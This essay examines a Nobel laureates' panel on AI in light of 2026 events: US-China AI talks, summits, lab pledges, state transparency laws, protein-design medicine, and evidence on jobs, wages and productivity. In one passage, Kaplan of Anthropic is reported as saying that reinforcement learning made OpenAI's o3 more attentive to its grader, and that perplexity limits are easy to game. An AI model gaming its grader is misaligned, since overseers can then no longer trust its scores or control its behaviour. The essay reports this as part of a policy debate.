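The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to this argument, began to talk about it seriously in 2026. Their first attempt, when Trump and Xi met in May, ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). They held their first dialogue on AI in September, although Trump was publicly rejecting limits on AI at the time (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). By the end of Xi's visit to Washington, they had agreed on a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to ABC News (2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

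The incident channel has a precedent in the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after their messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The line made war by misunderstanding less likely but did not limit the number of weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the AI talks in similar terms in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US and China would share methods of testing advanced models and alert each other to serious incidents while continuing to compete.

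Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on one point, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He considered this one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

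This is more cooperation than one would expect from the table, and some of it concerns military decisions and misuse, where Hinton expected little. But the agreements are easy to keep, because "major" leaves room for smaller operations without a human, and "involved" could mean as little as pressing a button when a machine recommends it. None of the agreements limits how capable an AI system either country may build, and Hassabis's coordination problem calls for such a limit.

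### Summits and company promises

Hassabis told the panel that governments had started to discuss the wider issues at summits in Britain and South Korea, and that the next would be in France. He wanted "a higher intensity and more rapid discussion". The summits have since become less frequent. Britain's took place in November 2023, South Korea's six months later, France's nine months after that, and India's 12 months after France's, in February 2026. They have also moved away from their original focus on safety. The British meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, and the United States and China both signed its declaration. The French one was called the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its final statement. India's was called the AI Impact Summit.

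At the South Korean summit, sixteen companies, including Google, made the promise most relevant to Hassabis's hopes for the laboratories. They promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks, and to stop developing a model if they couldn't keep those risks below a level that each company would set for itself.

Two of Google's rivals went further on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend). It had also paused general release of new frontier models, the most capable kind, until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

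Anthropic was the first to hold back here, but the effect may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The pause on releases keeps new models away from criminals, but it also bears on Acemoglu's worry, because while it lasts Anthropic has better AI than its customers do.

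On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something closer to what Hassabis had asked for. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing a limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

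perplexity = 1 ÷ (average probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them. A model that gives the right word a 25% chance on average has a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking at random from four words. A model that gives it a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2, so a lower perplexity means a better model.

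A single number would make an agreement easier to check, but the choice of number is open to dispute. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers. This kind of training made OpenAI's o3 more attentive to its grader, so a badly chosen limit could make models harder to control.

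### Trust in science and in technology companies

The panel also discussed whether the public would listen to warnings from scientists or companies. Badawi asked about scepticism towards science among people in power. One laureate partly blamed scientists for not properly explaining what they are unsure of and where they disagree. There had just been an example in the discussion of AI, when Hinton did not tell viewers how wide a range of dates he had given three days earlier for smarter-than-human AI.

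Ruvkun thought "bad agents" were manipulating social networks and, when asked which ones, named Russia and Iran. He argued that science and technology have driven Western economies for 50 years, so an enemy of the West would want to damage them. He offered no evidence on air, but some existed. In August 2024, OpenAI said it had shut down ChatGPT accounts that an Iranian operation was using to write articles and posts about the American election. Most of the posts had attracted few or no readers. The case shows that a foreign state had tried to use AI for propaganda, but it does not show that foreign states caused the public's distrust of science.

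Another laureate pointed to businesses as culprits, saying that the energy industry would probably like people not to believe in climate change and that the tobacco industry hid what it knew about cigarettes and cancer. That led to a question about whether anyone can trust technology companies, which are "extremely concentrated", with AI if it is so important. The laureate who was asked declined to answer for an industry he didn't work in. Someone remarked that the panel hadn't talked about this risk, and the conversation moved on to vaccines.

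The tobacco example deserved more time. Cigarette makers could mislead the public for decades because the evidence was in their own files. AI companies likewise test their models before anyone else sees them, and outsiders can't easily tell what they found. Three American states have since passed laws aimed at this problem. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who speak out. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits. Large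 developers there will need one every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

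## Who would gain from AI, and who would lose?

In the chemistry part, Baker explained why the world needs designed proteins. He said evolution has supplied proteins for the problems living things met in the past, but people now live long enough to get neurodegenerative diseases, and they are heating and polluting the planet. Suitable proteins might evolve in another 100 million years, he said, but his laboratory is trying to design them now.

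Hassabis said that if it costs less to find out what proteins do, non-profits can afford to look for drugs against the diseases of poor countries, which large companies neglect because they see no return. He gave the example of a collaboration with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), which he called part of the World Health Organization (WHO). DNDi is actually an independent non-profit that works with the WHO.

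### From a protein's shape to a medicine

Most drugs are small molecules that stick to a protein and change what it does. To find one, researchers choose a protein that a disease depends on, work out its shape and look for a hollow where a molecule might fit. They make candidate molecules and test them on the protein, in cells and in animals. The best go into human trials, which start with a few people and end with hundreds or thousands.

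AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins, including those that drugs target. In 2023 the company Insilico Medicine reported that it had used an AlphaFold prediction to find a molecule that bound to a protein linked to liver cancer. The work took 30 days and required making only seven compounds.

Most of the time and money goes on the stages after discovery. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, often because they harm patients or because the chosen protein mattered less than researchers thought. An accurate picture of the protein prevents neither problem. DNDi's fexinidazole, the first all-pill treatment for sleeping sickness, shows how slow these later stages are. A German company had made the molecule and shelved it by the 1980s. DNDi came across it again in 2005, but European regulators didn't endorse it until 2018, so the work took 13 years even with an existing molecule.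 Hassabis was right that AI lowers the cost of discovery, but a charity still has to pay for the trials.

John Jumper, who shared Hassabis's half of the prize, set a stricter test at a symposium co-hosted by the National Academies, where he said his field will in the end be about "whether someone leaves the hospital or not". Designed proteins have passed this test once, in a small way. In 2022 South Korea approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine with particles made of proteins that Baker's colleagues at the University of Washington had designed. Most South Koreans had had other vaccines by then, and few wanted it.

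Results from human trials are mixed. A vaccine against two lung viruses, built on similar designed particles, reached mid-stage trials, and AstraZeneca bought the company behind it. Another company with roots in Baker's laboratory began trials of a designed cancer drug in 2021 and dropped the drug the next year. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis founded to build on AlphaFold, missed its target of starting human trials by the end of 2025.

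The laboratory results are more impressive. In early 2025 Baker and his colleagues published designed proteins that protected mice from deadly snake toxins. Snakebite kills around 100,000 people a year, mostly in poor countries, so this is the kind of neglected problem Hassabis had in mind. They also published designed enzymes that cut ester bonds, the type of link that holds polyester plastics together, but a factory that digests plastic waste is still a long way off. Researchers have already gained from AlphaFold. By the time of the discussion, over two million had used its main product, a free database of more than 200 million predicted structures. Patients mostly have to wait, since a drug based on a prediction from 2021 would normally still be years from approval.

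### Democracy, institutions and Africa

A KTH student asked about democracy and equality. The first laureate to answer, apparently Hassabis, said that powerful technologies are more or less neutral, and left the question about democracy to the economists. One of them, almost certainly Acemoglu, called AI an informational tool. He said it would do the most good if it gave citizens and workers reliable information they could use, and was "not just for somebody sitting at top to manipulate others". He thought such a tool was still a long way off.

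The same technology could help or harm a tenant who asks a chatbot whether a rent increase is legal. If the answer is right, she has information that only people with lawyers used to have. If the chatbot made the answer up, she may lose her home. If a property company paid for the chatbot and chose what it leaves out, she is worse informed than before and doesn't know it.

Acemoglu has since gone further, arguing that if AI will change every part of life, a democratic society can't leave its direction to experts. He also wants to keep AI systems within safe areas of use. The economist Joshua Gans collected and answered his posts in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). Gans objected that such limits would slow discovery and leave experiments to a few insiders. This objection is especially serious for Acemoglu, because he too wants to keep a small group from holding power over AI.

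His views on AI draw on his idea of inclusive institutions, which he described to Badawi as rules that spread political power and economic opportunity widely. They give people a voice and limit what rulers can do. A good constitution is not enough, because some countries change theirs "just like shirts". Badawi brought up Singapore and Malaysia, which prospered under authoritarian leaders. One of the economists answered that autocracies do worse on average, and that China grew after the late 1970s because it let people make their own decisions and keep what they earned. He didn't think this growth could last under an autocratic system. But he gave no date by which it should end, so the claim is hard to test even after more than four decades.

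When Badawi asked whether AI could help Africa develop, Robinson said it could, but only if institutions, politics and people's trust all changed. The idea of inclusive institutions explains why he put it so strongly. Suppose an app tells a farmer how to double her maize crop. She has to buy fertiliser first, and she will do that only if she expects to keep the extra maize. If a local official can seize her land or the only buyer sets the price, the advice is of little use to her.

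Kenya's M-Pesa, a service for sending money by mobile phone, is a partial counterexample. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that it had lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of the country's total, out of poverty. Kenya did not have to transform its politics first, but it did need a central bank willing to let a phone company handle people's money. The case therefore still supports a weaker version of Robinson's point, that a technology may need only one or two institutions to work well.

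### Do new jobs replace the old ones?

Badawi then asked about jobs. One of the economists saw a huge risk that people would feel useless and unable to contribute, and that their communities would suffer. When Badawi asked if technology had ever displaced workers on a massive scale, someone, evidently Acemoglu, said that it had in the early Industrial Revolution, when some people's real wages fell to a third of their earlier level within 20 years and things took 90 years to get better.

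The opposing argument was that new technology creates new kinds of work. For example, the printing press ruined people who copied books by hand, but publishing then created many new jobs. Acemoglu agreed that new jobs can appear but denied that this happens automatically. In his view, policymakers, scientists and technologists have to work to create new tasks for people.

His wage figure fits the handloom weavers of northern England, who earned more than 20 shillings a week in good years at the start of the 19th century and less than 10 by about 1820. Prices also fell after the Napoleonic Wars, so the weavers' buying power fell somewhat less than their wages. Automation was only part of the cause, since Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820 and some 240,000 handloom weavers. Too many people had also taken up weaving after spinning machines made yarn cheap and the work profitable.

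A wait of ninety years is at the long end of historians' estimates. Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%, which means workers waited about 60 years for a proper share of the gains. Others think wages began to rise earlier.

Acemoglu said that the half of Americans without college degrees had almost no growth in real income from 1980 to about 2015, though he admitted to "exaggerating a little bit". About two-thirds of American adults over 25 had no bachelor's degree in 2015, so the group was larger than he said. He was roughly right about pay. Men with only a high-school education earned less per hour than in 1980, while women did better. His claim is less accurate as a description of living standards, because the middle 60% of households had over 40% more income after taxes and benefits in 2015 than in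 1979, according to the Congressional Budget Office.

In *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d’intelligence artificielle générale*, the French version of an article for *Nature*, Acemoglu (2026) cites his research with Pascual Restrepo. They found that automation did much to widen American inequality after 1980, and that many of the places most exposed to industrial robots lost jobs and pay even as productivity rose.

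The economist Tyler Cowen put the opposite case to Acemoglu in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). Cowen credits automation with most of the prosperity since the Industrial Revolution. He noted that American wages are high and that labour's share of income, adjusted for pay in company stock, has slipped only from 62% to 60%. Acemoglu replied that automation raises wages over the long run only when combined with new tasks, which make up 40% to 50% of the work Americans do now. He said carmakers in Japan, South Korea and, to some extent, Germany redesigned jobs when they brought in robots, unlike American carmakers.

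The carmakers are Acemoglu's best evidence because they had much the same robots but made different choices. Cowen replied that the new tasks often come from machines too. Acemoglu accepted this, so they differ mainly over whether companies will create enough of these tasks without being pushed.

Hinton's own forecast about radiologists shows the risk of predicting jobs from what a machine can do. In 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals now use AI widely for medical images but are short of radiologists, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* Besides reading a scan, a radiologist checks it against the patient's history, decides how urgent it is and signs the report.

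### Jobs and pay since ChatGPT

The best evidence of harm comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect, and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. Employment rose by about 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

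Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of these young workers was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. This was mostly because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it to help them work.

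Google economists blamed the gap on interest rates, and other critics blamed overhiring by technology firms, according to Fortune (2026). The gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and in some occupations it was already growing before ChatGPT was released. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

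Danish records, by contrast, show no effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to monthly records of their pay and hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. An earlier version (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025) estimated average time savings of 3% and found that little of the benefit reached wages. The Danish records stop in December 2024, 18 months before the American ones, so they can't show whether the more capable systems released since then have affected pay or hours.

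British pay did not change suddenly either. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), which analyses 279,709 employees, finds that the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations had been narrowing since 2017 and continued to narrow after ChatGPT's release. By contrast, *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) associates a large increase in exposure (one standard deviation) with 17.5% lower wages within a year. The Danish and British data show no association that large, and one year in one city's labour market is weak evidence for one.

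Together, these studies count against the claim that AI had already caused mass job losses by mid-2026. They also give some support to Acemoglu's view that adjustment isn't automatic, because people looking for a first job seem to be losing out, and it doesn't help them that other people have kept their jobs.

### How much richer will AI make people?

Two years after the panel, Acemoglu still expected little from AI in the near term. Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), a Chinese translation of an essay he published that July, gives his reasoning. He thought AI would be able to do simple office and mental tasks that make up about 20% of the work in the American economy. Because electricity and computers had spread slowly, he expected companies to automate only a quarter of that within ten years, or 5% of all work.

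His forecast for productivity multiplies four numbers: the share of work AI could do, the part of it that companies can profitably automate, the saving on each task, and labour's share of costs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with other numbers, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets side by side:

Acemoglu: 20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% ≈ 0.66% over ten years

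Aghion and Bunel: 60% × 50% × 40% × 57% ≈ 6.8% over ten years

The tenfold difference comes from three smaller differences multiplied together. Aghion and Bunel chose three times as much work exposed to AI as Acemoglu did, about twice as much automation and one and a half times the saving. If Acemoglu's numbers for exposed work and automation were both twice as high, his result would be four times as high, at 2.7%.

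Acemoglu concedes that the models have improved faster than he and many others expected. But he has kept his estimate low. It was about 0.55% when Lichtenberg (2026) interviewed him in June for *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. His reason is that few companies have found applications that change how they work. That is a fair reason for caution about the automation number, but better models ought to raise the share of work AI could do.

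Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. If AI caused half of the extra 1.3 points, it raised productivity roughly as much in one year as Acemoglu expects it to in ten. However, the two measures differ, because Brynjolfsson's also rises when companies buy more equipment. He also said that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend.

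Five economists at or working with Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, worked out three possible futures for 2030. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the main results:

| Scenario | Tasks done by AI | Size of economy compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% larger | little change |
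| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% larger | 4.6% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 32% larger | nearly 12% |

These are scenarios, not forecasts, and an AI company has an interest in people believing that its products will matter. But the wealthiest scenario also has the most people out of work, so someone might hope that Acemoglu is right that the gains will be small.

In July 2026 Acemoglu signed a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Sixteen Nobel laureates were among the first signatories, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Signing can be consistent with his earlier views, because the statement is about what "may" happen and his comment on signing was about redirecting AI to benefit workers. Economists remain divided over the effect on jobs. Of 16 surveyed by the Wall Street Journal, eight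 expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

### Hinton on profits and fascism

Badawi asked Hinton whether higher productivity would be good for society. Hinton said it ought to be, because there would be more goods and services for everybody, but he expected the opposite "because we live in a capitalist society". He thought the gains would go to big companies and the rich while other people lost their jobs, and that the wider gap between rich and poor would be "fertile ground for fascism".

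There is some evidence that owners will gain more than workers. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, predicted that AI would widen the gap between income from capital and income from work. But he found it unlikely to increase inequality as much as earlier automation had, because it affects groups of workers more evenly. *Working with AI* (2025) supports this with data on how people use AI. Its usefulness in an occupation correlates only weakly with pay (0.13). The mass job losses in Hinton's argument are still a forecast.

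The most speculative step in Hinton's argument is the one from inequality to fascism. Acemoglu said something similar when he told Lichtenberg that, judging by history, one would expect revolutions if 30% or 40% of new graduates couldn't find work, though he added that revolutions are unpredictable. The 1930s only partly support Hinton's claim. Germans who had lost their jobs were more likely to vote Communist than Nazi. In the United States, where about a quarter of workers were unemployed in 1933, voters had just elected Franklin Roosevelt. Economic misery makes people want change, but the kind of change they get depends on their parties and institutions.

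Redistribution would stop this chain of events before it reached Hinton's conclusion. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. AI raises output to 130, but workers now get 52 and owners 78. A tax that moves 8 from owners to workers would restore the workers' 60 and leave the owners with 70. Moving 26 would make both groups 30% richer than before AI. Hinton's conclusion therefore depends on governments not redistributing the gains, as he knew. Earlier in 2024 he had told the BBC that he had advised the British government to adopt a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

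Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that the American public supports a basic income and a job guarantee as well as retraining, while experts strongly prefer targeted help such as retraining. But money alone would not resolve the worry about dignity that one of the economists had raised a few minutes before Hinton spoke, because people who live on a government payment can still feel useless.

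Acemoglu would rather change the technology. He, David Autor and Simon Johnson want "pro-worker" AI, which their paper, quoted by Conversable Economist (2026), defines as technology that makes human skills more valuable. His usual example is a tool that shows teachers where each pupil is struggling. But a school could use the same tool to manage with fewer teachers, so officials would find it hard to know which inventions to support. The economics writer Noah Smith was also not persuaded by the general case for changing the technology, in Noahpinion's *Book review* of Acemoglu and Johnson's *Power and Progress*.

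One of Acemoglu's proposals would not require officials to judge which tools are good for workers. He says American tax rules give a company a cost advantage of 20% to 25% if it uses a machine for a job that a worker could do at a similar cost. If the government taxed income from work and capital equally, companies would lose that reason to automate.
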